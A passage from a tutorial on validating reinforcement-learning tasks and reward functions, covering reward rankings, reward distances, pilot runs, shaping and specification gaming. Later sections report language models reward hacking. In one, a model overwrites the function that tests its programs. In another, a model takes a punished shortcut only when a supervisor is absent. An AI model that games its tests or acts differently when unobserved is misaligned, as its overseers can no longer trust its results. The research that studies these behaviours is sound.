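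| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop at the pad until time runs out | 30 | 1 | −6 |

Under the first draft, the highest-scoring of the four strategies wastes 48 steps, and a robot that never reaches the goal earns nearly three times as much reward as one that goes straight there. The first repair, which gives the reward only once, removes the gain from repeated looping. But finishing in 12 steps now has the same return as finishing in 60, so the robot has no reason to hurry, and looping still scores one point more than standing still. The second repair ranks all four strategies in the order the designer intended.

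The reward function may still fail the test with gambles. If standing still is the safe default, going straight to the goal is success and looping until time runs out is failure, then p = 6 / 14.8, or about 0.41. A robot that reaches the goal on 41 per cent of its runs and wears itself out looping on the rest has the same expected return as one that never moves. If the designer finds this too lenient, they might double the penalty to 0.2 per move, which raises p to 0.61. But looping and then finishing would now return −2, below standing still, and the ranking of single trajectories would be wrong again. The designer has to find a compromise using these two numbers or change something else in the task.

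### A score for agreement

With a dozen trajectories there are 66 pairs, and it helps to have a summary. In the paper that introduced the driving example with returns of 10, 0 and −50, Muslimani and colleagues propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, to the designer's ranking and the reward's:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

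P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the designer's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. The ranked items may be single trajectories or probability distributions over them, and the designer may leave some pairs unranked.

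The corridor's four strategies make six pairs, and the designer ranks all of them without ties, so Y is 0.

| Reward function | Same order (P) | Reversed (Q) | Tied by the reward (X) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad pays once | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55 |
| Pad pays nothing, moves cost 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A low score is a clear warning, but a high score needs more careful reading because the coefficient gives every reversal the same weight. In the corridor from the previous section, the reward with a penalty of 0.6 per step reverses only the bottom two strategies and scores 4/6, or 0.67. A reward that ranks eleven of twelve trajectories correctly but gives the highest return to the one the designer likes least reverses 11 of the 66 pairs and also scores 0.67, even though a capable learner would learn the worst behaviour on the list. Designers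 should therefore check the reversed pairs as well as the score, starting with any that involve the trajectory with the highest return.

The score also depends on which trajectories the designer includes. If the corridor list had contained only going straight to the goal and staying still, the first draft would have scored a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour. They took theirs from partly trained agents, which requires some training before the test, but they note that human demonstrations would also work. A designer can also create useful pairs by taking a good trajectory and making it worse in just one respect.

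To test whether the coefficient helps people, they ran a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. The study used a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step, it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1. The performance metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Earlier work by Booth and colleagues had found that practitioners struggle to write a good reward function for this seemingly trivial task.

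Each participant saw 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert" and then repeatedly chose between two ready-made reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. When they also saw each function's coefficient, they did so 93 per cent of the time, and a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95 per cent. They also rated the work less demanding, at 1.96 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.19.

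The improvement is large, but the task was narrow. The researchers produced the trajectory ranking from the performance metric itself, without a human expert. The time participants spent choosing did not include the time needed to make a ranking. Most choices were also between reward functions with very different results. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one function trained agents that went without hunger for fewer than 2 steps in 200 on average, while the other trained agents that did so for about 30 to 50. The study shows that people can use the coefficient to distinguish a usable reward from a nearly useless one, which they often failed to do by reading the numbers. It provides little evidence about choosing between two rewards that are both roughly right.

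Muslimani and colleagues also checked whether 12 trajectories are enough. They scored 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200, then measured the correlation between the two lists of scores. Over 50 repetitions, the correlation averaged 0.83 for sets of 12 (standard deviation 0.11) and 0.93 for sets of 25 (standard deviation 0.04). Some sets of 12 therefore matched the large set noticeably less well than others, so ranking 25 is probably worthwhile when the trajectories are short. These results come from a tiny grid, and a task with more ways to go wrong may need many more trajectories.

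### Tuning and training a reward on the score

In that study, participants only chose between finished reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a small craft has to touch down between two flags. All participants watched 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preference for each pair, and they saw every clip's return after each change to the weights. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

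Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent of the time in the group of five without it. The second group's standard error was also 0.20. For five scores between 0 and 1, that is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly worked at all. One more success in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably, so the result is encouraging but not firm. Both groups could already see which pairs the weights reversed, so the gain came from having one number to aim at. Tuning was still slow, and participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

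That effort led the researchers to let an optimiser do the tuning. The coefficient itself is no use for this, because it changes only when a pair switches order, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it exactly where it was. Their *Soft-TAC* replaces the count of pairs with a smooth curve. For each pair, y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if the person preferred the second, and the training procedure maximises the average of

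y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where α controls how sharply the curve rises from −1 to 1. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient.

Cross-entropy loss, the usual alternative, penalises a pair more heavily the further the reward function gets it wrong. Under Soft-TAC, a pair that the reward function gets badly wrong has almost no influence on the fit. This helps when the label is a mistake or the reward function lacks the features to explain it, but it risks nearly ignoring a correct label on the only pair in the set that includes a crash.

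The differences between the new method, Soft-TAC, and cross-entropy were not statistically significant on three standard tasks. In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy. Soft-TAC's advantage in Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and the two methods performed about equally in Hopper. Agents trained on the environment's own reward did far better than those trained with either method, scoring 2,540 in Hopper against about 1,011 for Soft-TAC. The differences were clearer in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the methods were trained on preferences for shorter lap times. Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, while cross-entropy gave it 0.5, and laps took an average of 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with cross-entropy.

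Once a designer has tuned or trained a reward until it agrees with a set of ranked pairs, those pairs can no longer test it. A reward with eight weights may match 15 pairs by luck. The designer should keep some ranked trajectories out of the tuning and score the finished reward on those.

### Distances between reward functions

Some researchers compare two reward functions directly, without ranking any trajectories. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one set of rewards from the other does not work. The difference can be huge even when both rank policies the same way, as happens when every reward is multiplied by a million. It can also be tiny when the rankings are opposite, as with a very small reward and its negative.

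Gleave and colleagues designed *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It has two steps. The first converts each reward function R to a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels out:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 when the two forms are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

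In an example of the first step, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step that ends in the kitchen, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. A second designer adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen.

| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
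| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the move from hall to kitchen earns 2. With both rooms equally likely, the average reward for a move is −1 from the kitchen, 1 from the hall and 0 overall. The standard form is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as for the plain reward. The two columns match throughout, so the distance is 0. Without the conversion to standard form, the correlation would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38, although the two rewards always lead to the same best policies.

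Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits what a designer can lose by optimising one reward in place of another. For the best policies under each, the loss in return is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K reflects how well the sampled transitions cover those that the two policies make. This can be a very loose limit. With uniform sampling on a grid of 13 cells with 3 actions, K could be as high as 13² × 3 = 507. At γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the loss is below about 811 times the reward's typical size. In their experiments, the distance was a better guide to how well training would go than this formula suggests.

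Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, later criticised EPIC because its guarantee covers only the best policies. Their *STARC* distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss over all pairs of policies. Unlike EPIC, they also cancel harmless shifts of reward between an action's possible next states, but they require the user to supply the environment's dynamics. EPIC deliberately leaves the dynamics out so that the comparison still holds if they change. As a result, it evaluates rewards on transitions that may never happen, where a learned reward function can be wildly wrong. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced a third distance, *DARD*, which uses the dynamics to avoid this problem. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

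All three distances are limited because they require a second reward function that the designer already trusts. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and a designer who had one could freeze it. The distances are more useful for checking a new version of an accepted reward, such as a faster rewrite of the code or an approximation that takes less computation. If the new version is within 0.05 of the original, any candidate's distance from the original is at most 0.05 more than its distance from the new version. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models learned by different methods, because a large group in close agreement may be more likely to be right. This is weaker evidence than a trusted reference, since models trained on similar data can share the same mistake.

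## Whether the intended strategy can be carried out and found

A task can be useless even if its reward function ranks every behaviour correctly. The intended strategy may be infeasible, meaning that no policy can carry it out, or feasible but not discoverable, meaning that no learner finds it in time. In either case, every method in the comparison scores badly, and the researcher learns little about the methods.

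Whether the intended strategy can be carried out depends only on the task, but whether it can be found also depends on the learner and how long it trains. A laboratory with a thousand processors may find a strategy that a student with one processor has no realistic chance of finding.

### Running a reference solution

To show that a task is feasible, the designer writes a reference solution, which may be a scripted policy, a recorded human demonstration or a worked answer, and runs it through the same environment and reward code that the learners will use. In the corridor under its corrected reward (10 for reaching cell 12, a penalty of 0.1 for each move, nothing for the charging pad), the script moves right twelve times. The episode should end on step 12 with a return of 8.8. Running the script can reveal mistakes that a calculation on paper would miss. If the code gives 8.9, it has probably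 left out the penalty for the last move. If the episode stops on step 10, somebody has left an old time limit in a configuration file.

The script has to work under the learner's restrictions. A script that guides a robot arm by reading a cup's exact position from the simulator can show that the arm is able to lift the cup, but a learner that gets only a camera image may be unable to tell where the cup is. The script should also run from many start states. If it lifts the cup from 95 of 100 positions, either the other five are out of reach or the script is weak, and it's worth finding out which before treating 100 per cent as the best possible score.

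A single working policy shows that the task is feasible. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is infeasible, because the script may have a bug or the verifier may reject correct work. To show that a task is infeasible, the designer needs an argument, such as that a robot that moves one cell per step can't reach a goal at cell 61 in 60 steps.

### Pilot runs and what a failed one proves

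The designer tests discoverability with *pilot runs*, which are training runs made to test the task before the freeze. It's best to use several standard learners, each with several random seeds.

The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated-body tasks that Tassa and colleagues released in 2018, is a good model. Its designers ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised each task until at least one agent solved it correctly and they judged the physics stable and not open to exploitation. Tasks that some agent could solve went into the benchmarking set, and the rest went into a separate extra set.

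Requiring one successful agent seems about right. If every agent had to succeed, the remaining tasks would be poor for comparing methods. Putting the unsolved tasks in an extra set is also sensible, since it keeps them available without presenting them as validated.

A verdict of this kind goes out of date as learners improve. *V-Simba* (2026), which tests a method for learning control from images, still uses the suite but leaves out its easy tasks because they are no longer difficult enough. The verdict also depends on the training budget. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for building learning agents, sorted the suite's tasks into four categories, from trivial to hard, and ran each for what its authors considered enough steps. A hard task with a trivial task's budget could easily look impossible to learn.

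A pilot run can fail because of the task, the learner or the budget. *Acme* reports results on the Behaviour Suite, a collection of small experiments that each test one ability, such as exploration or memory. Only some of the agents, including R2D2, performed properly on the experiments that require memory. A designer who had tried only the other agents might have discarded a good task.

A single setting of the learner can be enough to keep it from finding the intended strategy. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports training ten agents on the true return in Boat Race, a small gridworld in which the agent should circle a track. The agents were trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, at a discount factor of 0.9, and all ten learned to circle the track. The paper reports that with a lower discount factor, the agent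 gives no credit to the reward tile it is heading for and never learns the circuit.

Pilot runs can also fail by chance. If a learner solves a task in a third of its runs, three pilot runs will all fail about 30 per cent of the time.

A few further checks can narrow down the cause:

- If the reference solution works, the task is feasible, so the designer can rule out that explanation.
- An easier version of the task tests the learning code. With the corridor's goal moved to cell 4, uniformly random actions reach it in about nine episodes out of ten, so a learner that still fails almost certainly has a bug.
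- A much longer run tests the budget.
- Starting episodes close to the goal tests whether exploration is the obstacle. If the learner succeeds from there but not from the normal start, it can learn the end of the task and just never gets that far.

If nothing works, the designer knows that these learners failed with these budgets. That is a good reason to keep the task out of a comparison, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible.

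A successful pilot run also needs checking. The Control Suite's designers wanted a task solved *correctly*, and a high return alone doesn't establish that. A task designer may also be tempted to adjust the reward until a favourite learner succeeds, which would bias the comparison towards that learner.

### Random behaviour in the corridor

Most agents trained from scratch act almost at random at first, so how often random actions reach the goal is a rough guide to whether the agents will discover it.

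When a robot in the corridor picks left, right or stay with equal probability, each step adds 2/3 to the variance of its displacement. After 60 steps, the standard deviation is √(60 × 2/3), or about 6.3 cells. Cell 12 is about two standard deviations away, and the robot reaches it within the time limit in just under one episode in ten, so a learner should see its first success quickly.

If the goal is moved to cell 40, the reference solution still works, because 40 moves fit within 60 steps, and it returns 10 − 4 = 6. The four strategies also keep their intended order. But cell 40 is more than six spreads away, and random actions reach it in fewer than one episode in a billion. At a million episodes a day, the first success would take more than two and a half years on average. The reward is correct and the solution is easy, but a learner that explores by acting at random will almost certainly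 never solve the task.

Even in the shorter corridor, the learner could settle on doing nothing, because that improves on its random starting behaviour. A robot that acts at random makes about 39 moves per episode, counting those against the wall at cell 0, and the penalties for them total 3.9. Its one-in-ten chance of reaching the goal adds about 1, so its expected return is about −3, whereas standing still returns 0. This ranking is correct, since a robot that wanders and rarely arrives is worse than one that stays still and avoids wearing out its wheels.

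If a learner collects eight episodes before its first update, the probability that none reaches the goal is 0.44. In that case, the episodes with the highest returns are the ones in which the robot moved least, so the update makes the robot move less, and success becomes even rarer in the next batch. The learner may recover if it keeps exploring, but otherwise the robot may stay in cell 0 until the budget runs out. With the goal at cell 40, nearly every batch has no successful episodes. The large crash penalty in the driving example creates the same problem.

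The designer can shorten the corridor, start some episodes closer to the goal, provide demonstrations, or use potential-based shaping, which gives the learner extra reward along the way.

### Shaping that preserves the ranking

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. With Φ as the designer's score for each state, the robot earns something for moving to a state with a higher score and pays it back if it returns. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra reward adds up to

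(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The Φ terms for the intermediate states cancel, so episodes from the same start state keep their order if Φ is zero in every state where an episode can end.

The same cancellation applies to each individual decision. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

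Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward may make the learner prefer a worse policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. They trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. The corridor's first draft had this kind of bug, because it subtracted nothing when the robot left the charging pad. A potential of 1 at the pad and 0 everywhere else would add 1 for each arrival and subtract 1 for each departure, so looping would gain nothing.

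One potential that Ng and colleagues suggest is based on distance to the goal. In the corridor, Φ can be the cell number, which is 0 at the start and 11 just before the goal. With γ = 1, a move to the right now earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, a move to the left earns −1.1, and staying still earns 0, so the learner gets useful feedback on its first step.

The condition about the end of an episode is easy to get wrong in code. An episode in the corridor can end at the goal or when time runs out. Suppose a programmer sets Φ to zero at the goal but forgets to do so when time runs out. The table shows the result and includes one extra strategy.

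| Strategy | No shaping | Φ is zero at every ending | Φ is zero only at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Walk to cell 11 and wait there | −1.1 | −1.1 | 9.9 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop at the pad until time runs out | −6 | −6 | −4 |

With the mistake, the best policy is to stop one cell short of the goal and wait. The robot then keeps the reward of 11 it collected on the way, which the step into the goal would cancel. If Φ is also zero at the time limit, the final step subtracts the 11. A learner can anticipate this loss because the robot observes how many steps it has left.

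Knox's advice to keep shaping separate from the true reward matters even more when researchers compare methods. The shaping formula contains the discount factor γ, which may differ between methods during training. A potential also carries knowledge about the solution, in this case the way to the goal, and a reader needs to know if only some of the methods use it.

Shaping also helps some algorithms much more than others. One that learns from individual steps can use the 0.9 at once. But the cancellation that makes the shaping safe also leaves every total from the same start shifted by the same amount, so an algorithm that only compares the totals of whole episodes gains nothing.

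In the corridor, the reward stays fixed at 10 for the goal and −0.1 per move. Researchers may add shaping to any method during training if they report it, but they score every method on the unshaped return.

### Sampling from a language model

A language model does not start from nothing. It may already solve some of the tasks some of the time, so the designer can estimate discoverability without training it. The designer draws repeated answers from the starting model, runs them through the verifier and counts the successes. If each answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success among k answers is

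1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This number matters because of how researchers often train such models. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, explains the standard method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of k answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for answer i,

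Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the average and the spread of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If all k answers fail, each has the average reward, every advantage is 0, and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all k answers succeed. A task can therefore be too easy as well as too hard. With rewards of only 0 and 1, a group is useful with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. For groups of eight:

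| Success rate of a single answer | At least one success in 8 | Both successes and failures in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 7.7% |

It is best to estimate p separately for each task, because an average over tasks overstates how many groups will contain a success. If the model solves half the tasks 20 per cent of the time and the other half never, its average is 10 per cent. The formula then predicts a success in 57 per cent of groups, but the true figure is 42 per cent, and the tasks it never solves contribute nothing.

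A model may be able to learn a task even if none of its sampled answers succeed. If 64 answers all fail, the true success rate may still be as high as 4.6 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all 64 about one time in twenty. At that rate, 31 per cent of groups of eight answers would contain at least one success, which is plenty to learn from.

Tan's thesis gives an example of learning from a low starting rate. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose automatic verifier tries to prove that each program satisfies its formal contract. The model wrote eight answers to each of 618 training tasks. Its mean reward on held-out tasks was 0.022 before training, peaked at 0.581, and ended at 0.539.

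A verified program earned 1 and one that only built without errors earned 0.1, so the average reward of 0.022 means that at most 2.2 per cent of the programs were verified. If the training tasks were about as hard as the held-out ones, at most 16 per cent of groups contained a verified program at the start, or two or three groups in each batch of 16 tasks. The smaller reward must have helped, because in groups with no verified program it still distinguished programs that built from those that didn't.

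Many of the contracts were weak or gave the answer away, and some of the later gain came from the model learning to exploit them. Tan therefore filtered a larger collection of Dafny problems, keeping 1,149 of 2,334, and trained on those. The mean reward on held-out tasks started at 0.003, climbed to 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. So the model could learn even from that low starting rate, but it later lost most of the improvement.

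This mixed pilot result is hard to interpret. Tan next used a 30-billion-parameter model, allowed up to four attempts per task and showed the model the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 per cent before training to 31.1 per cent at the end. The model, the number of attempts and the reward had all changed, so it's unclear which of these changes caused the improvement. But the result suggests that the filtered tasks did not cause the earlier decline.

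### Models that settle too early

A capable starting model can also make the intended strategy harder to find. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted a set of small test environments for language models and found that the models quickly settled on nearby behavior that earned reward.

In some of the environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent's reward differs from a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. This function covers both reaching the objective and doing so safely. An agent that does nothing may score lower on it than one that reaches the objective unsafely, so an agent cannot easily look safe by staying idle.

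Çağatan and Zhao gave each model a text drawing of the grid, the symbol that represented the model and the list of moves, but not the objective. They trained models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four and at most 50 steps per episode.

Boat Race is the clearest case. The agent should circle a track, and it earns reward for entering each of four arrow tiles in the clockwise direction. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow instead. At the two larger sizes, their reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a failure of exploration. The model can navigate the grid well enough to go straight to the nearest reward, GRPO strengthens that behaviour, and the model never completes a lap that GRPO could strengthen instead.

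That explanation is incomplete, because the reward does not favor the lap. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prints the board and the rewards, which are 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise and −1 for every step. The track has eight cells, and every second one is an arrow. An agent that drives round it receives 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, and so does an agent that keeps stepping on and off one arrow. Both receive a total of 25 over 50 steps, so even a learner that had sampled a thousand laps would have had no reason to choose them. Çağatan and Zhao's own results fit this. The one untrained model that completed laps received an average reward of 24.07, barely more than the 22 for going back and forth.

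Absent Supervisor, another of the environments, has a similar problem. A short path to the goal crosses a tile that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the short path earns a higher reward, so a model that takes it is maximising its reward correctly. In both environments, comparing returns before training would have exposed the fault.

Island Navigation is better evidence of a discovery problem, because its reward and performance function are the same. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and both events end the episode. The three smaller models learned to head for the water, and Çağatan and Zhao suggest that they mistake it for the goal. Each step reduces the reward by 1, so ending quickly in the water scores higher than wandering for a long time, and GRPO reinforces the mistake, much as in the example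 of the idle robot in the corridor.

The Island Navigation task is feasible. GPT-5-mini averaged 45.98, close to the maximum, without any training on it. The training code also works, since models of every size learned another environment, Distributional Shift, with the same set-up. At 14 billion parameters, one run learned to reach the goal on Island Navigation, but other runs with the same settings did not. A designer who had piloted the task with a single run at that size could have concluded either that the model could learn the task or that it could not.

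Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes. This changed nothing on Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation.
- On Absent Supervisor, they asked the model to consider unexplored parts of the grid. It explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it.
- They let the model see its last ten steps instead of two, also without effect.
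- They added a bonus for randomness in the model's output. A small bonus made no difference, and a larger one reduced the output to nonsense.

They used groups of four episodes throughout. A behaviour that the model produces 1 per cent of the time appears in only about 4 per cent of such groups, so larger groups seem worth trying, as do a few demonstrations before training. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because GRPO as they used it compares the total rewards of whole episodes.

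Withholding the objective also made the intended strategy harder to discover. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, the model's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A designer who wants to study exploration may have good reason to hide the goal. Otherwise, it's simpler to state it in the instruction before freezing the task.

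### When the misbehaviour is what researchers want to study

Some researchers deliberately build a flaw into a task so that they can compare ways of stopping a model from exploiting it. The model has to be able to find the exploit as well as the intended strategy, because if it never finds the exploit, every intervention appears to work.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an environment of this kind. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solves programming problems, and the flaw lets it overwrite the function that tests its answer. Before training, 0.09 per cent of its responses exploited the flaw or tried to. With 256 responses per training step, that rate would produce an attempt about once every four steps. The model found the exploit within 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, about 79 per cent of its responses passed only because the model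 had replaced the test, and in another 14 per cent it replaced the test even though its answer was correct.

The low starting exploit rate shows that training produced the behaviour, so the interventions could be tested on preventing it rather than on correcting a habit the model already had. The high final rate leaves plenty of room for an intervention to make a difference. The researchers also trained the model on the same problems without the flaw, and the exploit rate stayed at about zero. They had to choose a set of problems large enough for the model to learn ordinary programming from it, and hard enough that cheating became worthwhile within a reasonable number of steps.

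A small change before reinforcement learning can remove the exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for the same kind of cheating, the model first imitates worked examples and then goes through reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed every example of cheating from the first stage and left the second unchanged, cheating stayed near zero for the whole run. This works well for preventing cheating, but a researcher who used that model to compare penalties or monitors would find them all equally successful, because the model had never learned to cheat.

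## Searching for unintended strategies that score well

A reward function can rank every behaviour on the designer's list correctly and still give the highest score to one that is not on the list. The shaping mistake in the previous section leaves the four corridor strategies in the designer's order, so the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would be a perfect 1. But the highest-scoring policy is a fifth one, which waits at cell 11.

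*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes several real cases from a collection of around 60. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching it, and the arm learned to flip the red block over. If the blocks are the same height, flipping the red block earns about as much as stacking it and is much easier. An unintended strategy can therefore cause trouble without scoring higher than the intended one. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track led the boat to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

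In a very small task, the designer can calculate the optimum. Under the corridor's corrected reward, the robot can earn the 10 only once and needs at least 12 moves to do it, so no strategy returns more than 8.8. A program can get the same answer by working backwards from the last step to find the best action in every situation. The robot can act from 12 cells, with 60 possible values for the steps left, so there are only 720 situations to check. This method would have immediately revealed the strategy of waiting at cell 11. Simulated robots and driving tasks have far too many states for this, so their designers have to search, and it makes sense to start with the probes that take the least work.

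### Probes that need no training

The easiest test is to use the actual reward code to score a policy that does nothing. "Nothing" can be ambiguous. For a car whose action is an acceleration, for example, it could mean zero acceleration, which keeps the car cruising, or full braking, which stops it. It's also worth trying policies that hold each action constant at its minimum or maximum, and one that ends the episode as soon as it can.

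*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes two cases that show why policies that do nothing are worth testing. In the Atari game Riverraid, the reward was for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents survived by exploiting a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues. In a traffic simulation, the policy controlled automated cars joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. The larger policies stopped the automated cars before they could join. The more numerous cars on the main road then never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. A script that only held the brake would probably have exposed this fault in a few episodes.

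The next check is to score random actions. If they score nearly as well as the reference solution, the reward barely measures the task. A much lower score doesn't show that the reward is good, though. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which compares methods that use language models to write reward functions, train policies on them and revise them. While developing their own method, the researchers screened rewards for robot-arm tasks by checking that each one gave a scripted expert a higher score than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they dropped it. It is still worth running because it takes only a few seconds and would catch a sign error.

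Scripted shortcuts take more thought. The designer goes through the reward term by term and asks how a policy could collect each one without doing the task. If the reward pays for an event, can the agent undo the event and repeat it? If it pays for progress, can the agent stop just short of the end? If it measures height, speed or distance, what else has that height, speed or distance? The designer then writes the most promising answers as short scripts and compares their returns with the reference solution's. (An agent with access to a computer may also attack the program that assigns the reward, which needs probes of its own.)

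### High scores for hopping backwards

Such scripts can find gaps in rewards like those of HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort. The crawling reward replaces the posture term with terms for a low body and a position inside a tunnel. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes no term in either reward for how the legs move or which way the body faces.

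The researchers examined 67 learned policies on the two tasks. Nine exceeded 75 per cent of the reference reward (the reward function that comes with the environment). The robots flailed frantically, and raters judged all nine policies unnatural. Reinforcement learning often produces strange movements, so the researchers wrote two policies by hand to test whether the reward was at fault. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned ones. The fault is therefore in the reward, which gives high scores to these movements however they arise.

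On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so the sample contained almost no natural gait to compare with the strange ones. The study shows that hopping backwards scores well, but not that it scores better than walking. A designer would want to compare the hopper's return with that of a reference solution that walks properly. The policies were also trained on rewards written by a language model. The HumanoidBench reward was used to score them and, in several of the methods, to choose between candidates. Nine in 67 is therefore a poor guide to how often direct training on that reward would go wrong.

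The same study compared scores with human judgement on four suites. Two raters watched 257 clips and rated how fully each policy had completed its task. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rank correlation between ratings and scores.

| Suite | Clips | Mean score | Mean human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World MT10 (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
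| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (care robots) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |
| All four | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On HumanoidBench, policies did better on the score than with the raters, because the score rewarded movements that the raters did not consider walking or crawling. On Assistax, policies did better with the raters, because the camera was often too far away to show whether the robot's tool was touching the patient. A low correlation can therefore mean that the reward is wrong or that the raters couldn't see enough. A log of contact forces immediately shows that one Assistax policy, which scored well at scratching an itch, at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with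 more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

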